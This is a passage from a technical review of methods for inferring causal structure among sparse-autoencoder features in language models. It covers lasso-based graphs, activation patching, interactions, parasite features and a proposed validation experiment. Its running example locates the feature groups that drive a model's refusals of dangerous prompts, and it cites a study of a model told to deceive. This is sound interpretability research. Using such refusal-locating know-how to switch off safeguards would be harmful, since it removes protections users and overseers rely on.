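Yin and colleagues also report an arrow from eating at layer 8 to hunger at layer 9, which they describe as appearing anti-causal, since people get hungry before they eat. The arrow isn't evidence of an error, because a network processing text about both can compute the two concepts in either order.

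They also report a clearer mistake, an arrow from hunger at layer 11 to "-self" at layer 12, which they attribute to sentences containing both concepts. One is "He said that himself was hungry." Since "hungry" comes after "himself", causal masking prevents a hunger feature that is active only at "hungry" from affecting the "-self" feature at "himself". CircuitLasso can't take this into account because it averages each feature over all the tokens in a sentence before running the regression, which preserves the layer order but discards the word order.

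The last step of these circuits has a different problem. Yin and colleagues use the features at layer 12 to predict linguists' labels of whether a sentence is grammatical. GPT-2 doesn't output these labels, so the final arrows describe a new classifier that takes GPT-2's features as input.

The regression isn't a very good classifier either. With the best penalty, it classified 95.7% of the training sentences correctly but only 72.8% of new ones. With a penalty strong enough to remove nearly all the weights, it still got 69.1% right. There are almost four times as many features as sentences, so the regression can easily fit the training set by chance.

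Yin and colleagues tested the chosen features by ablating them in GPT-2, and found that their circuits did about as well as those of SHIFT, a method based on interventions. This is better evidence that the features matter to the classifier's output, but it comes from intervening. They ablated single arrows only inside the regression model, so those tests can't show whether GPT-2 contains the arrows.

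In a more practical test, they trained classifiers to infer a person's profession from a biography, using data in which gender and profession were correlated. They picked out gender-related features by hand and set them to zero. For the language model Gemma-2-9B, this raised accuracy on balanced data from 70.8% to 81.5%, compared with 77.1% for SHIFT. It took 107 seconds, while SHIFT took 908. Because the classifier reads the features directly, zeroing them is a useful way to remove a bias from it, but the method involves no arrows between layers.

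### Arrows inside a single layer

Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, try to infer the directions as well. They trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, using 300 questions from each of three reasoning data sets, and kept the 64 most frequently active features for each set. If C is the matrix of feature activities, with one row per question, they choose weights W that minimise

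$$\lVert C - CW \rVert_F^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert W \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 h(W), \qquad h(W) = \text{tr}\left(e^{W \circ W}\right) - 64$$

The first two terms are another lasso. In the third, W∘W is W with every entry squared, and the trace of its exponential grows with the strength of every cycle in the graph. The trace equals 64 only if there are no cycles, so minimising h pushes the graph towards having none.

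The three graphs have between 226 and 260 arrows, which join 11% to 13% of the possible pairs. The correct number is zero, because features in the same layer don't affect one another. At best, the arrows show which features tend to be active together because of earlier layers and the prompts.

The directions are also sensitive to the scale of each variable, because the fit depends on it. Let Y := X + e, where X and e are independent with variance 1. An arrow from X to Y leaves a variance of 1 unexplained in each variable, or 2 in total. The reverse arrow leaves 2 in Y and 0.5 in X, or 2.5 in total, so the method correctly prefers X → Y (ignoring the small penalties). Recording Y in units twice as large cuts its variance to 0.5. The totals become 1.25 for X → Y and 1 for Y → X, so the method now prefers the wrong direction.

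The scale of a feature is partly arbitrary, since we can double its activity and halve its direction vector dᵢ without changing the rebuilt activations. Yin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that methods in this family can succeed on simulated data just by sorting variables by variance. CircuitLasso avoids that problem because its variable order is fixed in advance. *Glyph* (2026) uses a related method to map clinical concepts and warns that its "edge directions do not establish causal relationships".

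Meherab and colleagues evaluate their graphs with a *Causal Fidelity Score*. They set one feature to zero, measure the average change in the features that its arrows point to, and divide this by the same quantity for a random feature. The score is the average of this ratio over 20 features with many outgoing arrows. Their graphs scored 5.65, compared with 3.38 when they picked features by variance, 2.48 by activity, and 1.03 at random.

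These ablations don't take place in GPT-2. The method computes the change in CW, the prediction of the fitted model, so the effect of removing feature i is simply

$$\Delta_i = (\text{average weight of its outgoing arrows}) \times \sum_n |C_{ni}|$$

where n runs over the questions and the average includes only weights above 0.01. A graph with every arrow reversed could also score well, because its effects would follow from its own weights. To test whether one feature affects another, Meherab and colleagues would have had to change the activations in GPT-2 and run the later layers.

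The score is also high partly because of how it is calculated. Many random features have no outgoing arrows, so their Δ is zero. The formula then divides by 0.001 instead and caps the ratio at 10. If just over half of the random features had no outgoing arrows, and the other ratios averaged 1, the score would already be 5.65. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that many ratios reach the cap, but conclude that the true score is even higher. They suggest comparing only with random features that have outgoing arrows, which would test the fitted model more fairly but still wouldn't test GPT-2.

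The score for random picks is also puzzling. If half of the features had no outgoing arrows, comparing random features with other random features should give at least 2.75. The paper instead reports exactly 1.032 for all three data sets, so this baseline may come from a different calculation.

### Links between tokens

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, also work within one layer, but they use the order of the tokens. Their model of the features z at token t is

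$$z_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{20} B_\tau z_{t-\tau} + M z_t + \varepsilon_t$$

The matrices B hold links from features at earlier tokens, M holds links between features at the same token, and ε is independent noise. Song and colleagues prove that, for a single time lag, the data determine both the features (up to their order and scale) and the directed links between them. The proof assumes, among other things, that the links are sparse, that every combination of feature values is possible, and that no two linked features at the same token have exactly the same earlier causes.

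In simulations that satisfied the model's assumptions, the recovered features had a correlation of about 0.9 with the true ones, even with 1,024 features. One earlier method ran out of memory above 200 features, and another couldn't handle more than 16.

They then fitted the model to one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, using 50 million tokens of existing text. In legal documents, they found an arrow from a feature for "appeals" to one for "affirmed". The strongest arrows elsewhere included one from words such as "senate" to formal verbs such as "deny", with a weight of 0.99. Another ran from nationalities to the nouns that follow them, with a weight of 0.81. Within a single token, an arrow linked months to full dates, but its weight was only 0.02.

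These patterns are sensible, but they are probably patterns in the text. Features in the same layer don't affect one another across tokens either, so any real effect would have to pass through later layers or the generated text. Here, the model was reading documents that people had written, so the word "affirmed" would have been there, and would probably have activated its feature, whatever the model had computed at "appeals". One could test for a real effect by suppressing the "appeals" feature at an earlier layer, keeping the text fixed, and checking whether the "affirmed" feature changes.

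The proof doesn't fully cover these examples either. It requires an invertible map between features and activations. That is possible with 768 features, which matches the model's width, but the examples come from a version with 3,072 features.

*Understanding Language Models 2* argues that researchers should check whether features recur across training runs before looking for causal structure among them. This check matters because Delisle and Tan found that most of the important features in GPT-2 had no match in a second autoencoder.

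### Graphs without directions

*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* builds graphs with undirected links between features. After a screening step to reduce the number of candidates, it uses the lasso to predict each feature from the others and links it to those that still help with the prediction. It also compares the links with what resampled data would produce by chance. For features of Google's Gemma models, the graphs were sparse, changed little when the researchers resampled the data, and often linked features with related meanings.

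This is close to the first half of 2G-VecCI.Full. Sparse graphs are encouraging, because Wahl and colleagues found that their method worked best when groups had few internal links. But the second half, which conditions on the other group, would bring back the problems with hidden common causes and deterministic activations. *A13 — Causal Discovery (NOTEARS / PC)*, a web page on methods for studying circuits, proposes running the PC algorithm on a transformer's individual components rather than on two groups of them.

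### From association to effects on the output

Even a correct graph of features would not show how much each feature affects the output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that observational data generally can't determine this. Recorded prompts show the output only for the combinations of activations that occur in them, but an intervention can create new combinations.

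Suppose two activations, a and b, are equal on every recorded prompt. A network that outputs a and a network that outputs b then produce identical data, so no correlation, regression or independence test on that data could distinguish them. An intervention could, because raising a by one unit while holding b fixed raises the output by one in the first network and leaves it unchanged in the second.

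This problem arises in practice when samples are small. Guo and colleagues compared prompts only with others that had the same task, answer and length, which left at most 11 prompts in each evaluation set. Activations from 11 prompts can vary in at most ten directions, but the activation space has thousands of dimensions, so a typical steering intervention lay almost entirely outside the directions in which the activations varied. More varied prompts would reduce this problem, but only in directions where the model's activations vary.

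Guo and colleagues also tested predictions on four combinations of a language model and a sparse autoencoder, using GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that an observational method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose this example after seeing the results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

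The wider results are stronger evidence. Among ablations that had some effect, a regression on recorded activations predicted the correct sign of the effect in only 17% to 35% of cases. This is worse than a coin flip, probably because the regression uses only the last token's activations and so predicts no change when a feature was active only on earlier tokens. Gradients, which Guo and colleagues computed from the network's own equations, gave the correct sign in 91% to 97% of cases.

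## How do interventions show which feature group drives an output?

For a given prompt, an intervention can show whether an upstream group X affects the output through group Y, or whether X affects Y but Y doesn't affect the output. We replace Y's values, leave everything before Y unchanged, and see whether the output changes.

### Replacing a group's values

To measure a group's indirect effect on refusals, we need two prompts that differ in the relevant respect, such as a request for help with building a weapon and a similarly worded request for help with baking a cake:

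1. Run the model on the dangerous prompt x and record m, the probability of a refusal.
2. Run it on the harmless prompt x′ and record the values of the features in group G.
3. Run it on x again, but replace the group's values with those from x′ and let the rest of the network continue.
4. Subtract the new refusal probability from the original one. The difference is the group's indirect effect, IE(G).

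Suppose the model refuses x with probability 0.9 and x′ with probability 0.1, and the replacement lowers the probability of refusing x to 0.3. The total effect of changing the prompt is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the group's indirect effect is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

For sparse autoencoder features, step 3 means writing the new values back into the activations. Guo and colleagues do this without changing the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so reconstruction error doesn't affect the result.

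We can also measure how much of X's effect passes through Y. We replace X's values, let the network recompute Y, and record Y's new values. We then rerun the original prompt with X untouched and Y set to the recorded values. If X affects the output only through Y, the output changes as much as it did when we replaced X. If Y is a side branch, the output stays the same.

### When either of two groups is enough

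Suppose groups A and B are active on the original prompt and inactive on the contrast prompt. The table shows the output (1 for a refusal) in two possible networks.

| Values replaced | Either group is enough | The model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

If either group A or group B is enough to produce a refusal, patching only one of them has no effect, but patching both removes the refusal. Someone who tested one group at a time would conclude that neither matters. If the model needs both groups to refuse, patching either one removes the refusal, and so does patching both.

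Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the effect of a set is the sum of the individual effects plus interaction terms. For two groups,

$$\text{IE}(A, B) = \text{IE}(A) + \text{IE}(B) + I(A, B)$$

The interaction I is 1 if either group alone is enough to produce the output and −1 if the output requires both. Larger sets have an interaction term for every subset of two or more groups.

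It also helps to run the test in reverse, starting from the contrast prompt and copying in values from the original. If either group is enough to produce a refusal, copying in A alone now produces one. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs cases in which copying in any one of several redundant components flips the output but removing any one does not. The reverse test misses groups that work only together, which the original test can detect.

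Using both tests can still fail. If a refusal requires any two of three groups, changing a single group has no effect from either starting point, so we have to test pairs. With 20 groups, there are 190 pairs and more than a million possible sets.

Interactions like these occur in GPT-2 Small's circuit for the "Mary and John" task, where Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that interactions hide the importance of the backup heads when each is patched alone. They also found that patching all 144 attention heads lowered the preference for the right name by 3.68 logits, less than patching only the 26 heads in the circuit did, so indirect effects aren't shares of a fixed total.

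The contrast prompt also affects how closely the forward and reverse tests agree. For GPT-2 Small, the two tests ranked the heads similarly when the contrast prompt swapped the two names (a rank correlation of 0.92), but much less so when the prompts differed more (0.51). For GPT-2 Medium, the correlation with the more different prompts was only 0.15.

Another kind of interaction can arise when one component feeds the next. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, consider a component A, with original output a₀, and a later component B that computes b = ma + c. If we patch A, then B recomputes and stays on this line. If we patch B, then A stays at a₀. Now take any explanation of the output and add a multiple of

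$$(a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$$

This term is zero in both tests, so neither test can rule it out. To detect it, we have to change A and then measure B's effect again. Among explanations that are cubic polynomials, patching one component at a time leaves 30% of the dimensions untested when there are two linearly connected components, and 71% when there are five.

The interaction may still be small in practice. When Kadu and colleagues changed an earlier head in the "Mary and John" circuit, the effect of a later head changed by only 2.6% of its typical size in the median run. They treat this result as exploratory.

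### Gradient approximations

Exact patching requires a separate run for each feature, which is slow for a dictionary of thousands. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once from the gradient of the output, which takes one backward pass through the network:

$$\text{IE}(i) \approx \left(f_i(x) - f_i(x')\right) d_i \cdot \nabla m(x)$$

The estimate multiplies the change in feature i by how steeply the output changes along that feature's direction. Guo and colleagues found the estimate almost exact for small changes. For changes as large as the feature's highest recorded activity, it nearly always had the right sign. At five times that size, the estimate was off by more than half in most cases.

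They also tested whether each method could identify the candidate feature with the largest measured steering effect. The gradient did so in 16 of 28 cases, an observational importance score in 3, and a regression coefficient in 1.

Attribution patching estimates a group's effect by adding up the estimates for its members, so it leaves out interactions. We can write the network in which either A or B is enough as m = A + B − AB. The slope is 1 − B with respect to A and 1 − A with respect to B, so both slopes are zero when A and B are active. Attribution patching therefore gives A, B and the pair an effect of zero, although the pair's true effect is 1.

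A common refinement averages the gradient over several points between the two states. In this example the slope rises from 0 to 1, so A and B each get 0.5 and the pair correctly gets 1. But the scores are the same for a network whose output requires both groups (m = AB) and for one in which each group adds 0.5. Telling these three networks apart requires patching the groups both separately and together.

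### What does each kind of evidence support?

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about networks using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder" of causal questions. They apply it to refusals as follows.

| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict refusals? | We can read refusals off this layer |
| Intervention | Does replacing the activations change the refusal rate? | Intervening here changes refusals on the tested prompts |
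| Counterfactual | For one prompt that got past the model's safeguards, what change would have made it refuse? | This change would have worked for this prompt |

Evidence from one rung doesn't by itself support claims on a higher one. 2G-VecCI uses data from the lowest rung, so it needs added assumptions, such as faithfulness and the absence of hidden common causes, to reach a causal conclusion. Patching needs neither assumption, because we set the values ourselves. But a successful patch doesn't show that a layer contains *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result extends to new ways of tricking the model.

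We can test the effect of a single, fully specified change by running the same prompt twice and changing only the activations the second time, whereas we can't return a patient to the same starting state to try a different treatment. Joshi and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic about such changes when they consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Translating a question like "Would the model have refused if it had recognised the danger?" into a change of activations is harder.

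### Do correlations pick out the same features?

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while it judged statements true or false under an instruction to deceive. The researchers used a *probe*, a weighted sum of activations that separates true statements from false ones. They ranked 16,384 sparse autoencoder features by how closely each one's direction aligns with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer is to each feature. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. That is more than the roughly 0.6 expected by chance, but still a small overlap, and the rank correlation was only 0.10.

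They also removed sets of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer flipped.

| How they chose the 16 features | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Alignment with the probe, combined with recorded activity | 17.6% |
| High on both lists | 12.1% |
| Alignment with the probe alone | 6.1% |
| Sensitivity alone | 5.4% |
| At random | 0.8% |

The most effective set came from the probe and recorded activations, without gradients. So observational data can help find influential features, although it took an ablation to show that they were influential. The sensitivity ranking probably did badly because, unlike attribution patching, it doesn't account for how active a feature is. These results come from one layer of one model on one task.

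In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) found that among GPT-2 Small features that respond to particular names, the more selective ones tended to have smaller causal effects (a correlation of −0.56). The model was still right on 98% of prompts after 15 such features were removed at once.

*reward-lens* (2026) compares two rankings of the 64 components of reward models, which score other models' answers. One ranking uses each component's direct contribution to the final score, and the other uses patching. None of the six rank correlations was above 0.3, and three were negative. In one example, the last three MLPs contributed most directly, while patching had its largest effects in the first two layers. This makes sense because all later layers depend on the early ones. But each comparison used only one pair of answers.

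The relationship was stronger in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), which matched features from two sparse autoencoders to 22 target features. Closer matches tended to have more specific effects when ablated (a correlation of 0.66). But in the autoencoder that the study deliberately degraded, ablating 17 of the 22 matches had no effect. One of these 17 closely matched its target's direction (a similarity of 0.92) but was never active when the target was present.

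Sometimes an intervention contradicts the causal explanation that a correlation suggests. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines why a small model, at one point in its training, does worse than chance at choosing a name. One possible cause was a direction in its activations that indicates whether a name has appeared before. Removing that direction made the model's choices worse, so the direction wasn't causing the problem.

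Aswal and colleagues give another example, from the model that follows links through a graph. The model barely needs its latent steps, yet they appeared to hold several possible paths and then settle on the right one, as if the model were searching. A control model without the loop showed the same pattern.

CircuitLasso, which uses only recorded activations, did about as well as gradient-based patching on InterpBench. But Vaidvanathan and colleagues found no measurable interactions in 99 of the InterpBench repository's 129 programs when compiled directly into transformers. The benchmark may therefore be easier than an ordinary language model for methods that ignore interactions.

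### Testing a whole algorithm

The interventions described so far measure a group's effects but don't identify what the group computes. An *interchange intervention* tests a proposed algorithm. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of two-digit addition, where the algorithm adds the ones digits, carries a one if necessary, and then adds the tens digits.

For 27 + 64, the algorithm carries a one and gets 91. For 18 + 11, it carries nothing. If we keep the first problem but use the carry from the second, the algorithm's answer becomes 81. We then run the network on 27 + 64, but replace the activations that supposedly hold the carry with those from its run on 18 + 11. If the network also answers 81, it passes the test for this pair. *Interchange accuracy* is the share of pairs for which the network and the algorithm agree after the replacement.

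A high score doesn't show that the algorithm is the only one that fits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They found:

- 85 circuits that each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly when run alone;
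- an average of 536 ways to interpret the neurons of each circuit as logic gates, or 45,543 interpretations in total;
- 159 ways to match parts of the network to one of just two candidate algorithms with perfect interchange accuracy, including matches for both algorithms.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations but still left more than one.

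These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement, since many of the circuits may differ by only a neuron or a connection. They are a problem for the claim that a chosen group is the mechanism behind the behaviour, but they don't affect the group's indirect effect, which is a single number once we fix the prompts and the replacement values.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found similar ambiguity in language models. They used an automated method that removes connections that have little effect when patched, and extracted 75 circuits for the same copying task from five Pythia models. Circuits extracted with common words looked different from those extracted with rare words, but connections found only with one kind of word also helped with the others, so the models may copy both in the same way. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the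 circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance.

Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow two different rules. The circuits in these transformers did differ in function. They also found that a common way of scoring circuits overstates their accuracy, by up to 85 percentage points, because it keeps every outgoing connection of each selected component instead of only the connections in the circuit. Researchers testing a feature group could make the same mistake if they replaced whole layers and credited the result to a few features.

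### Effects that patching creates

Patching can also make a feature appear to control an output when the network doesn't use it that way. Suppose a network's state has two coordinates. The first, g, is −1 if a sentence is about a man and +1 if it is about a woman. The second, s, makes the next verb singular if negative and plural if positive. In this network, g doesn't affect the verb, and s is −1 for all these sentences because they have singular subjects.

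We can now define a feature that reads only g but writes to both coordinates, adding 2 to s for every 1 it adds to g. If we replace the feature's value in a sentence about a man with its value from a sentence about a woman, g rises from −1 to +1, s rises from −1 to 3, and the verb becomes plural. Changing "man" to "woman" in the sentence would have left the verb singular, so the replacement gives the false impression that the feature carries an effect of gender on the verb.

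Sutter and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*. They prove that an invertible linear map can create one whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another steers the output. They found the gender example in Pythia-1B by searching for a map that would produce it.

The addition example is more worrying because the network might really compute a carry. In Llama-3.1-8B, Sutter and colleagues found a feature that changed the answer by ten, as a carry should. But removing the two dimensions it used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model barely depended on them. Self-repair, in which other parts of the network compensate, might explain the small drop. However, the direction that separated the problems was also at right angles to the one that changed the answer, whereas the two directions lined up for a genuine feature, whether a sentence's subject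 is singular or plural.

Sparse autoencoders also use different vectors to read and write each feature, so patching these features could create the same illusion. Sutter and colleagues raise this possibility but do not test it.

Patching may also create internal states that never occur in normal use. If A and B are always active together, patching A alone creates a combination that no prompt produces. According to Sutter and colleagues, earlier work by Grant and colleagues distinguishes harmless departures, which don't affect later layers, from harmful ones, which activate normally inactive pathways. In a related dispute, Makelov and colleagues argued that explanations are unfaithful if they rely on directions the model doesn't use, and Wu and colleagues replied that relying on such directions doesn't necessarily make an explanation unfaithful.

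Only an unusual combination can separate features that always vary together, so we can't test them separately while staying within the normal range. A reasonable compromise is to choose contrast prompts that differ as little as possible, and to check whether the patched activations resemble any that the model produces without intervention.

### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in a position paper titled *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that researchers should state the assumptions behind causal claims about networks, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusions would change if they were false. For activation patching, they list three:

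- the chosen components cover all the relevant pathways;
- the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway;
- the output measure captures the behaviour of interest.

The either-is-enough example violates the first of these if we patch only one group, and some patches fail because they violate the second.

Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. They also report finding no such section in another 30 papers, but this evidence is much weaker because the two assessors saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which couldn't have contained one. The assessors also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions.

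Kadu and colleagues respond to the proposal by working out, before looking at any outputs, which explanations a set of patches can distinguish. Méloux and colleagues discuss a more pragmatic view, that an explanation needn't be unique if it lets us predict and control the model. This view is fair for someone who only wants to reduce refusals on a known set of prompts, but riskier for someone who wants to know how the model will behave on untested prompts.

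*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that aims to use the results of some interventions to predict the results of others. The method starts with all the candidate explanations that fit the recorded data, runs an intervention on which they disagree, and discards those that predicted the wrong result. It repeats this until the remaining candidates agree on every allowed intervention. If the true explanation was among the original candidates, those that remain correctly predict the result of every allowed intervention.

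Khanzadeh and colleagues tested this on networks that classify images of three coloured digits, where a digit's colour matched its size in all the training images. The networks made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited one digit at a time, the networks' outputs differed from the answer based on shape 26% of the time. More images of the original kind couldn't have revealed this difference. The new method needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image to establish what a network was responding to.

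The guarantee fails if the true explanation isn't among the candidates. This happened when a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, and the procedure didn't detect it. Running 20 extra interventions, chosen at random, exposed the failure in 69% of the affected guarantees. The same failure could happen with feature groups if part of the effect travels through activations that the autoencoder misses.

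## How could the method be adapted to a network and tested fairly?

A network's wiring shows which of two feature groups comes first, so researchers can use it to check 2G-VecCI's answers. They have tested other analysis methods on systems they understood, and the results give reason for caution.

### Earlier tests on known systems

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Engineers know what every part of this chip does. Jonas and Kording recorded its 3,510 transistors while it started three video games.

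They first removed one transistor at a time. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, removing any one of another 1,565 had no effect, and the remaining 385 mattered only for some games. The transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, and none is specific to a game, so calling one of these 385 a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading.

They also used *Granger causality* to test the direction of influence between five regions of the chip. One region "Granger-causes" another if its past activity helps predict the other's future activity, beyond what the other's own past predicts. The test correctly showed that the decoders affect the status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator. But it also linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in one game it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Someone who checked only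 the first two results would have concluded that the method works.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, which didn't correct for the number of tests, found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The AI equivalent of the salmon is a network with the same architecture as the trained one but with random weights. It has learned nothing, so any learned mechanism a method finds there is an error.

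In one of the paper's experiments, simple classifiers predicted the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of BERT, an early language model. Predictions from every layer were much more accurate than guessing, but none were significantly better than those from the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Another experiment predicted the coordinates of places from their names. The model's first encoding of the names accounted for about 45% of the variance, and it still accounted for about 38% after passing through random layers.

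Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that autoencoders fitted to random networks often score about as well on automatic measures of interpretability as those fitted to trained networks. A recognisable label is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned a feature, and even weaker evidence that the network uses it.

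### A proposed experiment

The following experiment is a proposal. It needs an open-weight model with public sparse autoencoders, such as Gemma-2-2B.

1. Choose 100 pairs of groups in advance, spread over ten combinations of layers. Each group has 30 features from one layer.
2. Run 10,000 unrelated prompts and record both groups at the last token of each. Using one token per prompt keeps the samples independent.
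3. Remove the layer names, and decide at random which group to call X.
4. Run 2G-VecCI.Full with settings fixed in advance.
5. Compare the verdicts with the wiring.

Every feature should be active on at least 5% of prompts. At that rate, a test at the 1% level needs about 2,400 prompts to detect that two features never occur together, so 10,000 is enough.

The wiring shows only that the earlier group *can* affect the later one. To find out whether it does, we can patch the earlier group and see whether the later features change. Only pairs that pass this check have a known direction. We use the patching results to score the method's answers, so the method never receives them.

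### Controls

A method that always chose the earlier layer would get every one of these pairs right, so the experiment also needs pairs where that answer is wrong.

| Pair | Right answer | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Different layers, effect confirmed by patching | the earlier group | a broken assumption or a weak test |
| Same layer | no verdict | shared causes produce verdicts |
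| Layer 12 on an early token, layer 6 on the last token | no verdict | the method detects depth, not an effect |
| Different layers, with one group's prompts shuffled | no verdict | test errors produce verdicts |

In the third row, causal masking rules out an effect in one direction and layer order rules it out in the other. The groups can still be correlated because both depend on the early tokens. In the fourth row, shuffling pairs each prompt's X with another prompt's Y, which removes any real dependence between the groups.

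2G-VecCI seems most likely to fail the same-layer control, because shared causes alone produced a wrong result in the earlier example with medical and anxious prompts.

Swapping the labels X and Y should reverse the inferred direction, but this only checks for programming errors, because the swap always reverses the sign of the score. A harder test swaps the layers from which the two concepts' features are taken. If the first run uses danger features at layer 6 and apology features at layer 12, the second uses apology features at layer 6 and danger features at layer 12. The right answer is the layer 6 group both times. If the method picks the danger features both times, its result probably reflects how the two concepts occur together in the prompts.

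Groups should also match in size and in edge density before conditioning. When each group determines the other, the direction score depends only on which group has more edges before conditioning. We should therefore compare 2G-VecCI with a simple rule that names the denser group as the effect. On pairs with equal density, this rule can only guess, so any accuracy above chance must come from the conditioning step. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) uses a similar control for circuits, testing whether a score can rank the worse of two candidates higher even when both are the same size.

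The control with random weights is easy to misread. A random network still computes layer 12 from layer 6, so "the earlier group" is still the right direction, and finding it isn't a false positive. But if the method is as accurate on random networks as on the trained one, its success doesn't depend on anything the model learned. To test this, we can repeat the experiment on B random networks and compute

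$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks with accuracy at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Training a new autoencoder for each would be slow, so a faster version could use random directions instead of features in both the trained and random networks. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a compromise that trains only some parts of the autoencoder and leaves the rest at their random starting values.

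### Scoring abstentions

A single accuracy figure would be misleading because "causal direction cannot be determined" is the right answer for some pairs, while for others it means the method missed a real direction. For pairs with a known direction, we should report how many received a verdict and how many of those verdicts were right. In the El Niño test, for example, Wahl and colleagues got a verdict in 86% of cases (59% right and 27% wrong), so 69% of the verdicts were right.

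Whether that is good enough depends on how harmful a mistake is. If a right verdict earns one point and a wrong one loses one, the average is 0.59 − 0.27 = 0.32 points, compared with zero for never answering. If a wrong verdict loses three points, the average is 0.59 − 3 × 0.27 = −0.22, so never answering would be better.

For pairs with no effect in either direction, the test should report how often the method still assigned a direction. A method that always abstains would score perfectly here, so the measure is meaningful only alongside the other two.

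The same-layer pairs can also help set the threshold α, which has no fixed error rate. With 100 such pairs, we could choose the lowest α at which the method gives a verdict on no more than two of the first 50, then check it on the other 50. If few pairs with a real effect then score above α, the method can't distinguish effects from shared causes.

If the method gave a verdict on all 100 pairs with a known direction, it would have less than a 1% chance of getting 63 or more right by guessing. That figure assumes the pairs are independent, but they share a model and a set of prompts, so a good result would need repeating on another model. If the method then passed every control, it would be worth trying on systems whose wiring is unknown. If it gave no verdict on nearly all pairs, the likely explanations would be weak tests or groups in which conditioning changes no links.

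### Adding noise

2G-VecCI fails when each group determines the other, because conditioning on one group leaves no variation in the other. Adding independent random noise to the activations while the network runs restores some variation.

In the earlier example of two systems with identical data but opposite causal directions, we can add noise with variance 0.01 to every variable in the group that each system computes second.

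| True direction | Score without noise | Score with noise |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y | 1 | 2 |
| Y → X | 1 | 0 |

The correct verdict becomes stronger, and the wrong one becomes "cannot be determined".

A real network is harder to test, partly because the map between layers is nonlinear, so the tests need a regression to remove the effect of X. If the noise is 1% of a feature's variance, the regression has to explain more than 99% of the rest, or most of the residual will be regression error rather than noise. Larger noise makes this easier but disturbs the network more.

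The noise also has to reach each feature independently. Suppose we add equal, independent noise to every activation, and the vectors that read two features have a cosine similarity of 0.3. The noise in the two readings will then have a correlation of 0.3 while both features are active. If this correlation creates a link that wasn't there before conditioning, it counts as evidence for the wrong direction. Researchers can avoid this by choosing noise that is uncorrelated across the readings, which is possible if no reading vector in the group is a linear combination of the others.

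Even then, noise doesn't remove hidden common causes, such as the rest of X's layer.

The bigger objection is that adding noise is itself an intervention. We know what noise we added to X, so we can check whether it predicts Y. Because the noise is chosen independently of the prompt and everything else in the network, a correlation between it and Y would show that X affects Y, and we wouldn't need 2G-VecCI.

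Patching measures a feature's effect on Y with less data than adding noise does. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) describes a patch as a shift added to an activation, so adding noise and patching are the same kind of operation. Suppose the noise's standard deviation is a tenth of the feature's, and raising the feature by one standard deviation raises Y by half of Y's standard deviation. The correlation between the noise and Y is then about 0.05, which takes about 2,650 prompts to detect at the 1% level. With patching, two runs of a single prompt are enough to measure the effect on that prompt.

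Adding noise can test many features in the same runs, whereas patching tests one at a time. But the gradient of an output, computed in a single backward pass, also gives the effect of a small change in each feature.

### Supplying the layer order

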